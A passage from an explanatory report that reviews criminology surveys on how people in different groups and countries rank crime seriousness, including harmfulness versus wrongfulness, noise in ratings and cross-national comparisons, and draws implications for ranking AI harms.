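Respondents to a telephone survey there in July 1997 rated murder, rape, drug offences and robbery as the most serious crimes, and theft and criminal damage among the least serious. The researchers compared people by gender, age and education, and concluded that earlier studies had exaggerated the consensus, partly because of how those studies used correlations. However, they did not think the differences were large enough to make separate indexes urgent.

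Stylianou's review of the field reports more agreement between groups. As Borg and colleagues summarise it, demographic groups largely agree on the overall scale but differ on particular crimes, such as tax evasion and rape. This is compatible with the Hong Kong result, because a correlation over the whole list can stay high while groups disagree about a few crimes. Those disagreements may still matter a great deal to anyone setting penalties for those crimes.

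### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Two people may give different ratings because they hold different views, or because one of them was tired, misread a description or hesitated between a 6 and a 7. The simplest way to tell which is to ask the same people to rate the same crimes again a few weeks later. If they disagree with their own earlier ratings nearly as often as they disagree with each other, most of the disagreement is noise.

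Studies that give the same people the same task twice seem to be very rare. Walker's comparison comes close because it tested the same people with three methods, but the methods differed, and participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

Indirect evidence suggests that noise matters. In *Effects of Item Order on the Perceived Seriousness of Crime*, Evans and Scott (1984) changed the positions of several offences in a questionnaire, including violent, property, white-collar and morals offences. Earlier research had moved only one offence and found no effect. Evans and Scott found that a crime's rating shifted towards the severity of the crime just before it. Question order explained about as much of the variation in ratings as respondents' demographic characteristics did.

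If each person sees the crimes in a different order, this effect shifts each person's ratings differently and makes people seem to disagree more than they do. If everyone sees the same order, it shifts everyone's ratings in the same direction, so part of their apparent agreement comes from the questionnaire.

Vague descriptions add another kind of false disagreement. According to *Disagreements about Justice*, people who read an ambiguous scenario may disagree about what happened, even if they would agree on how much the offender was to blame once the facts were settled. One person might picture a "theft" as a stolen bicycle and another as a pensioner's lost savings. Clearer descriptions would remove this disagreement, but repeating the survey might not, because each person could picture the same thing both times.

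Some of the disagreement is clearly real, though. Borg and colleagues analysed postal surveys from three German cities, with 8,272 respondents in total. They fitted a model that places every crime and every respondent as a point on a flat map that all respondents share. The distance from a respondent to a crime represents how bad that person thinks the crime is, so two people at different points can rank the same crimes differently.

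On these maps, the crimes lay roughly along lines. Someone close to the minor offences gives them low scores and the grave crimes much higher ones, while someone far from all the crimes gives them similarly high scores. Older respondents, and those who cared more about security and tradition, tended to be further away. Random rating errors would not produce a link with age or values, so the model must be capturing some real differences. But it probably also fits some errors as if they were real differences, because it chooses each person's position to match their ratings, including any errors.

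An earlier experiment suggests that some people have no complete ranking of crimes. Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, had 80 students compare ten crimes in every possible pair. Their combined answers produced a neat scale, much like the one Thurstone found in the 1920s. But Borg found that 69% of the average data combined distinct subgroups of students, who divided the crimes into sets that they could not compare with one another in seriousness.

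A student might, for instance, have a clear order for thefts and another for assaults, but no settled view of whether a large theft is worse than a minor assault. If a survey forces a choice, the student's answer will look the same in the data as a firm opinion. Borg concluded that the scale describes a population and not the individuals in it. Paired comparisons for a reward model have the same weakness if raters cannot say that two harms are incomparable.

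Without repeat surveys, we can only calculate what different amounts of noise would imply. If people's first and second ratings of the same crimes correlated at 0.8, the ratings of two people with identical views would also correlate at only 0.8, because both would make slips. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.311 by 0.8 gives 0.39, an estimate of how closely two Baltimore residents' underlying views correlate. Those views would still differ on about 37% of pairs of crimes, so most of the disagreement would be real. If the repeat correlation were only 0.4, the estimate would rise to 0.78, and their views would differ on 22% of pairs.

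## Which harms and which people account for the disagreement?

However much of the disagreement is real, it varies by type of crime. People largely agree on where violent crimes rank, but property, drug, sexual and business offences rank higher or lower depending on who is rating. Often all the offences of one type shift together. In Baltimore, white and Black residents put the 12 victimless offences in almost the same order, but their average scores differed significantly for half of them. Their averages differed significantly for only one of the 30 violent offences and none of the 13 white-collar ones.

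For each type of crime, Miethe fitted an equation that predicts white residents' average score from Black residents' average score. If Black residents gave a violent, a property and a victimless offence an average of 6 each, the equations would predict white averages of 5.8, 5.4 and 5.1, so offences that tie in one group would be ranked in the other. Correlations within a single type of crime don't show this difference. If one group scores every drug offence a point lower, the drug offences stay in the same order relative to each other, but some burglaries and frauds now rank above them.

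White-collar crimes are hard to rank by severity because the label covers crimes ranging from price fixing to overcharging for repairs. In *Perceptions of White-Collar Crime Seriousness*, Simpson, Galvin and colleagues (2022) asked 2,050 Americans to rate ten white-collar crimes relative to a burglary. Respondents considered the crimes more serious when an organisation committed them than when an individual did, and ratings varied with race and political party. The researchers concluded that people may agree less about white-collar crime than about other kinds. They noted that white-collar crime often harms its victims indirectly, which makes the harm hard to picture.

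Severity ratings also depend on who the victim is. *Public and Police Perceptions of Crime Seriousness in England and Wales* (Levi and Jones, 1985) reports that survey respondents rated a £1,000 mail-order fraud on individuals as more serious than a £2,000 fraud on a large manufacturer. In Baltimore, Black residents gave slightly higher scores to frauds on consumers, such as using inaccurate scales to weigh meat, while white residents gave slightly higher scores to crimes against businesses, such as embezzlement. Miethe suggests that people rate crimes closer to their own experience as more serious.

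### Harmfulness and wrongfulness

Many criminologists think people rate a crime by combining how much damage it does (harmfulness) with how morally bad it is (wrongfulness). If so, two people can agree on both and still rank crimes differently because they weight harmfulness and wrongfulness differently. For example, one might give wrongfulness 70% of the weight and the other 30%.

| Crime | Wrongfulness | Harmfulness | Severity at 70% | Severity at 30% |
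|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal stabbing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Burglary of a few cheap items | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Carelessness that injures a worker | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

The burglary and the workplace injury swap ranks depending on the weighting, but the stabbing ranks first under any weighting because it has the highest score in both columns. Serious violence is usually both more harmful and more wrong than whatever people compare it with, which would explain why its rank is so stable. A racist insult and careless medical advice from a chatbot, by contrast, could easily swap ranks.

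The standard test of this idea is *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?* (Warr, 1989), a postal survey in Dallas. Warr sent questionnaires to 665 people picked at random from the telephone directory and received 336 usable replies, mostly from white residents. Harmfulness and wrongfulness turned out to be distinct, and respondents rated a crime's seriousness by whichever of the two they considered greater. A substantial minority saw no difference in how wrong the crimes were and judged them by harm alone.

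The relative weight of harmfulness and wrongfulness also varied by type of crime. *What Makes a Crime Serious?* (Akdeniz, 2020) reports that Warr found harmfulness to be twice as strong a predictor of seriousness as wrongfulness for violent or life-threatening offences, while wrongfulness was the only predictor for property offences. Rosenmerkel repeated the study for white-collar crimes in *Wrongfulness and Harmfulness as Components of Seriousness of White-Collar Offenses* (2001) and found that harmfulness was the stronger predictor. A burglary and a fraud are therefore likely to swap ranks when raters give more or less weight to harm.

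In Europe, wrongfulness has usually mattered more than harmfulness. *Taking wrongs seriously* (O'Connell and Whelan, 1996) reports a survey of Dublin residents in which the "badness" of an offence accounted for 42% of the variation in seriousness, and its impact on individuals for 10%. *Public Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime* (2020) reports a 2014 Belgian survey with 1,278 responses. It calls the public's reasoning "more moralist than consequentialist", meaning that people paid more attention to the wrongness of an act than to its results. The strength of wrongfulness and harmfulness as predictors varied between offences, but harmfulness was never the stronger of the two.

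The Belgian researchers therefore doubt that public ratings are a good measure of seriousness for policy. A government that used them to send police where crime does the most damage would be relying on ratings that mainly track something other than damage. The same doubt applies to anyone who treats severity ratings of AI outputs as estimates of harm.

There are two reasons to be careful with the Belgian result. The survey's instructions listed criteria for judging seriousness. These included both wrongfulness and harm, so they did not obviously favour either, but people may not reason this way unprompted. "Serious" is also closer in meaning to "wrong" than to "harmful", so part of the link between seriousness and wrongfulness may come from the overlap in the words' meanings.

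The balance between harmfulness and wrongfulness also varies between samples. Akdeniz put Warr's questions to students at a private university in Istanbul in 2019, and 258 of them answered every item. Across offences, harmfulness predicted seriousness as strongly as wrongfulness did. When Akdeniz analysed individuals' ratings of each offence, harmfulness was the stronger predictor for many more offences than wrongfulness. Two-thirds of the participants studied law, so the result may reflect the views of law students more than those of people in Turkey generally.

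Two dimensions may also be too few. *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025) criticises earlier research for often neglecting intent. Akdeniz describes a 1986 study by Fishman and colleagues, which found that personal injury and criminal intent together accounted for 78% of the variation in seriousness scores.

### Age, education, race and values

Sociologists have used crime surveys to test whether laws reflect judgments that most people share (consensus theory) or the interests of powerful groups (conflict theory). Jacoby and Cullen (1998) observe in *The Structure of Punishment Norms* that researchers seldom find either universal agreement or clear divisions between interest groups.

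Miethe's results for Baltimore fit that description. For each crime, Miethe calculated how much of the variation in residents' scores could be predicted from their race, sex, age, education and experience of being a victim, together with three combinations of these. With about 100 raters per crime, eight predictors would explain roughly 8% of the variation by chance alone. Miethe does not mention correcting for this, so the last column of the table shows the figures after the usual correction. The correction is approximate, partly because 20 of the crimes had 200 raters.

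| Type of crime | Variation explained | After correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 8.8% | 1% |
| White-collar | 10.8% | 3% |
| Public order | 13.7% | 6% |
| Property | 14.4% | 7% |
| Victimless | 18.7% | 12% |

A resident's background barely predicted how they rated a violent crime. It predicted ratings of victimless crimes better, but still left more than 80% of the variation unexplained. Most of the disagreement was between people of similar backgrounds, or was noise. A developer who balances a panel of raters by age, race and education will remove only a small part of this disagreement.

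Older residents considered victimless crimes more serious than younger residents did, and people with some college education considered property crimes less serious than people with none. White residents considered victimless crimes less serious than Black residents did, and property crimes more serious. The finding on race and property crimes is less secure than the others, because Miethe's equation for property crimes predicts a lower average for white residents than for Black residents at every point on the scale. The effect may appear only after controlling for education and the other characteristics.

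The three German city surveys suggest that age affects how far apart people rate crimes more than the order they put them in. This can happen in the researchers' model, where all respondents share one map of crimes but stand at different points on it, and a crime's distance from a respondent represents how bad it seems to them. Suppose fare evasion and robbery are 4 units apart, and two people stand at different distances from fare evasion, at a right angle to the line between the crimes. The first is 1 unit from fare evasion and, by Pythagoras, 4.1 from robbery. The second is 6 units from fare evasion and 7.2 from robbery. Both consider robbery worse, but the first considers it about four times as bad as fare evasion and the second only 1.2 times as bad.

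To fit the model, a computer moves the points until the distances match everyone's ratings as closely as possible. Stress measures the remaining mismatch and is 0 for a perfect fit. In the city of Pforzheim, where people rated 14 offences, Stress was 0.105. When the researchers randomly shuffled the ratings 500 times, the lowest Stress was 0.156, so a shared map describes the real ratings much better than random ones.

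People's positions on the map correlated at about 0.29 with age, and about the same with how much they valued tradition, conformity and security. Each therefore accounted for around 8% of the variation, while gender accounted for less than 1%. On the seven-point scale, respondents aged 60 or over gave an average rating of 6.65, compared with 6.17 for those under 40. The older group's scores were also closer together. Akdeniz cites a similar American finding that people with conservative religious beliefs saw less difference in how wrong various crimes were.

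However, the surveys could have missed some differences in how people rank the offences. In Pforzheim, 16% of respondents gave every offence the same score, nearly always the highest. Many of them probably think robbery is worse than fare evasion, but their ratings don't show it. The questionnaires also left out murder, rape and arson, which would have given people a reason to score lesser crimes lower.

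The model also fits some offences worse than others. If all 14 fitted equally well, each would contribute about 7% of the mismatch. Fare evasion contributed 19% and tax fraud 14%, compared with 3% for robbery and 4% for smoking cannabis. People's positions on the map predict how their views of cannabis differ, but their views of fare evasion and tax fraud do not follow from how they rate other crimes.

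### Police and public

In 1980 Levi and Jones surveyed 960 residents and 368 police officers in two police areas of England and Wales. The two groups agreed closely about violent offences and theft by a police officer. They disagreed more about fraud, burglary and victimless crimes, which members of the public also disagree about among themselves.

More than 40 years later, *A Comparison of Public and Police Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime* found a similar result in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The views of 2,528 residents and 396 police officers were alike but not identical. Both groups relied on harmfulness and wrongfulness but weighted them differently. Professional experience seems to change the order of crimes in the middle of the list much more than at the top. If the same holds for AI harms, the rankings of a safety team's experts could represent the public's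 views more reliably on weapons than on fraud or drugs.

### Does everyone agree on core wrongs?

The strongest evidence of agreement comes from Robinson and Kurzban's *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, in which people ranked 24 short scenarios by how much punishment the offender deserved. The scenarios included thefts, assaults, robbery, rape and killings, and some involved self-defence, duress or insanity, as law professor Orin Kerr explains in a review for the online law journal Jotwell.

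*The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) reports a Kendall's W of 0.95, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Unless the group is very small, W is almost the same as the average Spearman's rho between two of its members. A W of 0.95 implies that two participants would disagree about the order of only about 10% of the 276 pairs of scenarios, compared with 40% for two Baltimore residents. For comparison, Jones and colleagues cite values of 0.95 for judging the brightness of spots, 0.52 for travel magazine readers ranking eight destinations, and 0.095 for economists ranking 20 journals in their field.

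Robinson and Kurzban also had people rank 12 scenarios about contested offences, including drunk driving, drug offences, late-term abortion and prostitution, and these rankings varied widely. The task was the same, so the choice of cases must explain much of the difference between the two results.

In *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) list some of the widely shared principles behind the 24 scenarios: harming a person is worse than damaging property, causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly, and a greater injury is worse than a smaller one. They define the "core" of wrongdoing as whatever people from different backgrounds closely agree on. This definition rules out disagreement about the core, because any case that divides people falls outside it.

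The agreement is still informative because people who accept that both intent and injury matter could have weighted them differently, like the two raters in the example above, and produced very different rankings. The study therefore refutes the view, which Jones and colleagues found in much of the legal literature, that people's intuitions about punishment vary too much to be useful.

In *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2010) argue that claims of universal agreement ignore research showing deep disagreement about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. In their view, people judge an act by its social meaning, so they agree only when they see the same meaning in it. In *A Core of Agreement*, Braman and colleagues accept that the mental processes behind these judgments are largely universal, but say the resulting evaluations vary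 significantly between cultural groups.

Robinson and colleagues' reply gives an example that supports this argument. In one of the 24 scenarios, someone steals a clock radio from a car. If the thief took the ashes of the owner's father instead, they write, agreement would fall, because people differ over what the ashes are worth. The act would still be theft, which is in the core, but people would agree on how serious it is only if they valued the stolen item similarly.

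The criticism is less successful against what Robinson had claimed. Three years earlier, in *The Role of Moral Philosophers*, Robinson (2007) had already limited the claim mainly to core wrongs, and to how offenders rank against each other, since societies differ in how harshly they punish. The two sides ended up agreeing on a good deal, including that people dispute whether some conduct should be a crime at all.

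Neither side shows how much of a realistic list of harms falls inside the core. Jones and colleagues quote the legal scholar David Dolinko, who challenged readers to rank crimes including attempted burglary, insider trading, negligent killing with a vehicle, cocaine possession, and burning a cross outside the home of Black people who had just moved to a white area. A list of AI harms mixes scams, slurs, drug advice and weapons, so it is closer to Dolinko's list than to Robinson and Kurzban's 24 scenarios. We should therefore expect much less agreement than a W of 0.95.

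### Change over time

Robinson and colleagues also argue that core judgments are hard to change. They reason that if differences in income, education, religion and politics do not shift these judgments, a reform campaign probably won't either. But agreement between groups at one time cannot show that a judgment will last, because an event or a new law could change everyone's mind at the same time. *Realism on Change in Moral Intuitions*, a further reply to *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism*, treats how, and how far, such judgments can change as a central issue in the debate.

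Views do change on offences outside the core. Robinson and colleagues cite the American campaigns against smoking and drunk driving, which they think succeeded by showing that the conduct caused a kind of harm people already condemned. Showing this would move an offence up the ranking without changing anyone's view of how bad injury or death is.

Researchers have also looked for a rise in the perceived seriousness of white-collar crime. Simpson and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent, both on which white-collar crimes the public considers serious and on how these rank against conventional crimes. The surveys have used different scales, descriptions and comparison crimes, so it is unclear whether the inconsistency comes from public opinion or from the survey methods. In the 1977 national survey, for instance, a legislator's $10,000 bribe scored well above a $1,000 burglary. If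 the survey had included overcharging for repairs instead of the bribe, white-collar crime could easily have scored below burglary that year. Researchers would need to repeat the same descriptions on the same scale to detect a trend.

Homosexuality is a clearer case of change. The Baltimore list of crimes in the 1970s included it among the victimless offences. Americans have since become far more accepting of it, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not criminalise private, consensual gay sex.

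A change like this would barely lower the correlation between an old ranking and a new one. Suppose one offence falls from the middle of an 80-item list to the bottom, while the others stay in the same order. About 40 of the 3,160 pairs reverse, or 1.3%, and Spearman's rho is 0.98. A developer who relied on that figure and reused the old ranking could penalise a chatbot for helping a gay couple.

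## Do people in different countries rank crimes alike?

The first researchers to compare countries repeated Sellin and Wolfgang's Philadelphia survey abroad in the 1960s and 1970s, using a short list of violent and property offences. Respondents put these in much the same order as Americans had. But the lists mostly left out offences that countries still disagree about, such as homosexuality, and surveys with broader lists found less agreement.

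### Repeating the Philadelphia survey

Sellin and Wolfgang expected their results to hold in other Western societies, and suggested that later studies use 14 of their 141 offences. The 14 are five thefts of $5 to $5,000, a $5 burglary, two $5 robberies (one with a weapon), four injuries ranging from a shove to a death, a rape, and the theft of a car that the owner gets back undamaged.

*Towards the Measurement of Criminality in Canada* (Akman, Normandeau and colleagues, 1968) used the short list at 13 universities. *Cultural and Sexual Differences on the Judgment of Criminal Offenses* (Hsu, 1973) used the same list in Taiwan. *An Investigation of Differences in Value Judgments Between Youthful Offenders and Non-Offenders* (Velez-Diaz and Megargee, 1971) used all 141 offences in Puerto Rico, a Spanish-speaking US territory. In the table, the reversed pairs for Canada and Taiwan were counted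 from the published averages, while the Puerto Rican share was calculated with the formula for normally distributed ratings.

| Place | Raters | Offences | Correlation with US ratings | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2,384 university students | 14 | 0.96 | 7 of 91 (8%) |
| Taiwan | 239 male university students | 14 | 0.95 | 11 of 91 (12%) |
| Puerto Rico | 92 vocational school pupils and 83 young inmates | 141 | 0.70 to 0.74 | about a quarter |

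Four of Canada's seven reversals involve the minor assault, which was described differently there. Its Philadelphia score is the average of the scores for two acts, a shove and a beating, while Canadians read about someone who knocks a victim down. Without this offence, only three of 78 pairs reverse.

The Canadian and Taiwanese raters in the table were all students. Akman and colleagues also surveyed judges, Montreal police officers and white-collar workers, whose scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the students' scores. But none of these groups represents the general public.

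Ten of the 11 reversals in Taiwan follow a pattern. The Taiwanese men thought it worse to break into a building or threaten someone for $5 than to steal $5,000 without doing either, while the Philadelphia students thought the large theft was worse. The Taiwanese men also ranked some injuries lower than the students did. They put an injury that a doctor treats below the burglary, the unarmed robbery and the two largest thefts. They put armed robbery above an injury that needs hospital treatment and, by a tiny margin, above rape.

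Hsu also surveyed 60 female students, who rated rape as more severe than a fatal injury. Their scores correlated with the Taiwanese men's at only 0.84, compared with 0.95 between the men in Taiwan and Philadelphia. Hsu concluded that sex made more difference than culture. But rape and death have the highest scores on the list, so they have an outsized effect on the correlation. Counting reversed pairs doesn't support that conclusion, because Taiwanese men and women disagreed on the order of ten of the 91 pairs, about as many as the men in Taiwan and Philadelphia did.

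Hsu attributes the women's ranking to a Chinese tradition that treated a raped woman as disgraced and expected her to kill herself. However, Trynes describes a 1982 study by Lamp in which women also ranked rape first and men ranked murder first, so the pattern may not be specific to Taiwan. In Canada, women rated rape higher than men did, but still well below a death.

### The choice of offences

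The short list makes agreement easy because in 20 of its 91 pairs, one offence is plainly a worse version of the other, such as a theft of $1,000 and a theft of $50, or a fatal injury and a nonfatal one. None of these pairs were reversed in Canada or Taiwan. Of the other 71 pairs, where raters compared different kinds of offence, 10% were reversed in Canada and 15% in Taiwan.

The list also omits the offences that divide people most. Sellin and Wolfgang wanted an index of crimes that do visible harm and that victims report, so they excluded offences to which the victim consents and those discovered mainly through police work. These exclusions rule out most drug offences and prostitution. A developer who tested a severity ranking abroad using only violence and theft would see high agreement but would not learn how people there rank drug advice or sexual content.

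The much lower correlations in Puerto Rico came from the full list of 141 offences, which includes selling heroin and showing pornographic films to a minor. Differences in class and education, as well as culture, could account for some of the disagreement with the Pennsylvanians, because the Puerto Rican raters came from poor families and had completed about seven years of school on average.

Some of the disagreement between Puerto Rico and Pennsylvania is also noise. All the Puerto Rican raters judged the same 21 offences, but only 13 to 16 people in each group judged each of the other 120. The average ratings of the inmates and the pupils correlated at 0.98 on the 21 shared offences and at 0.84 on the whole list. If the two groups held the same views, only noise kept the correlation of 0.84 from being perfect. Correcting for that noise raises the Puerto Ricans' correlation with Pennsylvania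 students from about 0.74 to 0.8, at which the two would still rank a fifth of the pairs of offences in opposite orders. The correction treats the Pennsylvanian averages as free of noise, so the true agreement could be somewhat higher.

### Different habits with numbers

Sellin and Wolfgang hoped that people in other countries would agree on the ratios between offences as well as the order. If a robbery was three times as severe as a theft in Philadelphia, it should be three times as severe elsewhere. Where a score tripled in Philadelphia, it rose by a factor of 3.4 in Canada, which is close, but by a factor of just under 2 in Taiwan. Results also varied within Canada. Normandeau (1966), in *The Measurement of Delinquency in Montreal*, surveyed 232 French Canadian students in a pilot study, and their scores rose about fivefold where Philadelphia's tripled.

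These differences could mean that Taiwanese students see a smaller gap between a theft and a killing, or that they avoid very large numbers. Pease, Ireson and Thorpe (1975), in *Modified Crime Indices for Eight Countries*, argue that the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. They reanalysed results that Normandeau had collected from eight countries and published as multiples of the score for stealing one dollar. Five of the offences show the range.

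| Country | Fatal injury | Rape | Injury needing hospital | Armed robbery of $5 | Theft of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Canada | 28 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| England | 51 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Belgian Congo | 117 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Indonesia | 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Brazil | 15 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Mexico | 17 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

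The Congolese participants rated killing someone 117 times as bad as stealing a dollar, and the Taiwanese participants only eight times as bad. These ratios are hard to compare, because a country that is stricter about the one-dollar theft will seem more lenient about everything else, as with the bicycle theft in the American national survey. A dollar also buys more in some countries than in others, so the baseline crime varies.

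Pease and colleagues tried to remove differences in how countries used numbers. They subtracted each country's median score from its other scores and divided the results by the average distance from the median. On this scale, rape scored between 2.25 and 3.00 in seven countries and 0.48 in the Congo. A fatal injury scored between 7.9 and 9.3 in the three mainly English-speaking countries, between 5.2 and 5.4 in Taiwan, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico, and 12.8 in the Congo.

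Dividing a country's scores by their spread removes the effect of any habit of using large numbers, but if people there see bigger gaps between crimes, it removes that difference too. Pease and colleagues acknowledge that comparing ranks would be the least contentious approach.

The eight countries look much more alike when compared by rank. All of them put a fatal injury first, and all put rape above an injury that needs hospital treatment. The clearest exception is the Congo, where raters put a $5,000 theft above everything except a fatal injury. Pease and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected Congolese culture or an unusual sample. Another possibility is that $5,000 was worth so much more in the Congo that raters there were judging a more serious crime.

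### Translating a crime

The $5,000 theft is hard to translate because the same sum buys different amounts in different countries. Hsu converted each dollar into 10 yuan instead of the official 40, based on a personal estimate of what money bought in Taiwan and the United States. Hsu also replaced the stolen car with a motorcycle, because few people in Taiwan owned cars and raters there would have thought a car theft much more serious than Americans did. Taiwanese law had no separate offence of burglary, so Hsu had to stress in the descriptions of simple theft that nobody broke in.

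Each change made the wording less similar in order to keep the meaning the same. The choice of exchange rate probably mattered little. Among the Taiwanese men, a theft of a thousand times as much money scored only 1.8 times as high, so quadrupling the sums would have raised the theft scores by about 12%. That could change the order of crimes with similar scores but not move a theft from the bottom of the list to the top.

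Canada offers a better test of language, because students there answered in English or French under the same criminal code. The two language groups' average scores put only two of the 91 pairs of crimes in opposite orders. Unlike English-speaking students, French-speaking students ranked the $5,000 theft above both the armed robbery and the injury that a doctor treats. Translation therefore does not seem to change the order much for physical acts such as hitting or stealing.

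People can picture different events even when a crime description is translated faithfully. The descriptions give almost no details about the offender or the victim, and Pease and colleagues doubt that raters in different cultures fill in the same ones. Trynes found that groups agreed about as much when they read bare offence names as when they read short descriptions, and inferred that people do not picture a specific scenario. But that study took place only in New Zealand, where people may share a picture of a typical burglary that people in Indonesia do not share.

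### Morals and religion

For *Comparative Deviance* (1976), the criminologist Graeme Newman asked people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Sardinia, Yugoslavia and New York about nine acts, deliberately including some that were contested. Large majorities in every place condemned robbery, the theft of public funds and a factory's release of poisonous gas. Opinions differed widely on homosexuality, abortion, peaceful protest against the government, and failing to help someone in danger. New Yorkers were far more tolerant of homosexuality than Iranians or Indonesians were.

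Later surveys found a similar divide with longer lists. *Cross Cultural Perceptions of Offense Severity* (Skovron, Scott and Rao, 1987) compared ratings of 37 offences in the United States, India and Kuwait. American and Indian respondents rated the offences similarly, but Kuwaitis differed considerably from both, mainly because they considered offences against morals more serious. All three countries largely agreed about violent, property and white-collar crime.

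Poor translation or an unusual way of using the rating scale is unlikely to explain the Kuwaiti result. Respondents in the three countries also rated the severity of 17 penalties, some of them unfamiliar to Americans and Indians, and the rank correlations between countries were 0.98 or higher. Either problem should have changed the order of the penalties too.

Two countries that disagree about only one type of offence can rank a large share of pairs of offences in opposite order. Suppose seven of 37 offences concern morals, and one country ranks all seven below the other 30 while another ranks them above. The two countries then rank 210 of the 666 pairs, or 32%, in opposite order, even if they agree on every other pair.

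Evidence for the obvious explanation, religion, is limited. *Perceived Seriousness of Crime in the Middle East* (Al-Thakeb and Scott, 1981) found that respondents there considered moral offences about as serious as violent ones. Of the respondents' characteristics, religiosity best predicted how serious they considered crime overall, but all the subgroups compared ranked the crimes in much the same order. Within the region, religion may therefore have affected how severely people judged crime in general more than which crimes they considered worst, much as age did in the German surveys.

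The effects of religion and law are hard to separate when comparing countries, because Kuwait punishes some conduct that American law permits. If people learn from the law which acts are serious, Kuwaitis might rate those acts as serious whether or not they are devout. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Scott co-wrote both. Evans and Scott also wrote a third comparison of the United States and the Middle East, *Seriousness of Crime Cross-Culturally* (1984), which examined religiosity too.

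### Immigrants in Britain

Comparing people from different countries who live in the same place avoids some of these problems, since they use the same currency and live under the same laws. Los, Ignatans and Pease did this in *First Generation Immigrant Judgements of Offence Seriousness*, using the national crime survey for England and Wales. Between 2009 and 2015, victims rated the seriousness of more than 55,000 incidents from 1 to 20. The table shows the average ratings for incidents that victims reported to the police.

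| Victim's birthplace | Violent crime | Property crime | Vehicle crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 7.9 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Elsewhere in Europe | 8.5 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Africa | 8.1 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Asia | 9.3 | 8.8 | 8.9 |

Every group rated violent crime highest, including among incidents that victims did not report. Across all incidents, Los and colleagues found no reliable difference by region of birth in how people rated violence. But Asian-born victims rated property and vehicle crime as more serious than the other groups did. As a result, the gap between ratings of violent and vehicle crime was 1.8 points for British-born victims and 0.4 for Asian-born victims.

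These victims were rating their own experiences, so the incidents themselves may have differed. Asian-born victims could have lost more valuable cars, or had less money to replace them. Immigrants generally gave more weight to financial losses than British-born victims did. Among European immigrants, chipped teeth raised an incident's rating, but most other injuries did not. Los and colleagues point out that chipped teeth were the only injury on their list that would neither heal by itself nor be treated free by the National Health Service. Two people with the same values can therefore rank a theft and an injury differently because they would lose different amounts of money from each.

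Immigrants are also an imperfect guide to opinion in the countries they left. They chose to move, and some had lived under British law for years before the survey. Their agreement with British-born victims about violence may partly reflect what they learned in Britain.

### Where the evidence is thin

People in different countries agree mainly on how to rank physical harms, with killing at or near the top and serious injuries above minor ones. People everywhere also tend to rate larger thefts as worse than smaller ones. The comparisons provide much less evidence that countries agree on how large thefts rank relative to injuries, and the surveys in Kuwait show that they don't all rank moral offences and violence in the same order.

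Even the evidence for the shared part of the rankings comes from a narrow range of people. Sub-Saharan Africans are represented only by the Congolese scores, which came from an undescribed sample, and by African-born victims in Britain. Taiwan is the only part of East Asia included. The main Canadian and Taiwanese results came from students, as did the Iranian results in *Social determinants of the seriousness of crime* (2008). All of this research except the Iranian, British and New Zealand studies dates from before 1990, when far fewer people in most of these countries had finished secondary school and nobody used the internet as people do now.

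## Do people in different countries rank online harms alike?

In a newer survey, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, drug sales and the promotion of suicide (*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, 2021). The survey reached a wider range of people than most of the crime surveys, and its list of harms is closer to what a chatbot might produce. All the countries' rankings were clearly related, but no two were the same.

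### Severity as a sum of money

Participants imagined seeing an example of each kind of content on Facebook, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects. They said how much they would fine the person who posted it, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content. For both, they could name any amount from zero up in their own currency. They also rated how upsetting the post was on a five-point scale.

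Answering these questions for all 66 kinds of content took about 30 minutes in a trial, so each person in the final survey saw a random half of the list. This gave every item about 100 ratings per country.

A fine of 1,000 means something different in dollars and in Vietnamese dong, and a few people entered absurdly large sums. Jiang and colleagues dealt with the large sums by lowering the top 5% of answers to the value at the 95% mark. They then put everyone on a common scale with the formula

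rescaled answer = 550,000 × (answer - lowest) / (highest - lowest)

where "lowest" and "highest" are that person's own lowest and highest answers. Everyone's lowest answer becomes 0 and everyone's highest becomes 550,000, the median of the highest sums that participants entered. A country's severity score for an item is the average of its rescaled fines and removal sums.

The rescaling removes differences in currency and income, but it also removes some differences of opinion, as these invented fines show.

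| | Clickbait | Hate speech | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A's fine | $100 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Rater B's fine | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,900 |
| Rescaled answer for both | 0 | 61,111 | 550,000 |

Rescaling preserves the order of each person's answers but not the ratios between them. Rater A would fine terrorism ten times as heavily as clickbait, and rater B less than twice as heavily, yet their rescaled answers are identical. The rescaled answers also depend on which half of the list a person happened to see. If someone never saw the item on terrorism, their rescaled answer would be 550,000 for whichever of the other items they considered worst.

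### Where the countries agree

The correlations between countries' rankings averaged about 0.76, ranging from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Jiang and colleagues do not name the coefficient. If it is Spearman's rho and the usual normal assumption holds, India and the Philippines ordered about 14% of the 2,145 pairs of items differently, and Egypt and Vietnam about 27%. The 27% is close to Puerto Rico's share in the crime surveys, and both percentages are higher than the shares for Canada and Taiwan, where raters judged only the short list.

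Jiang and colleagues also sorted the 66 items into nine topics. The table gives the median rank of each topic's items, where 1 is the most severe.

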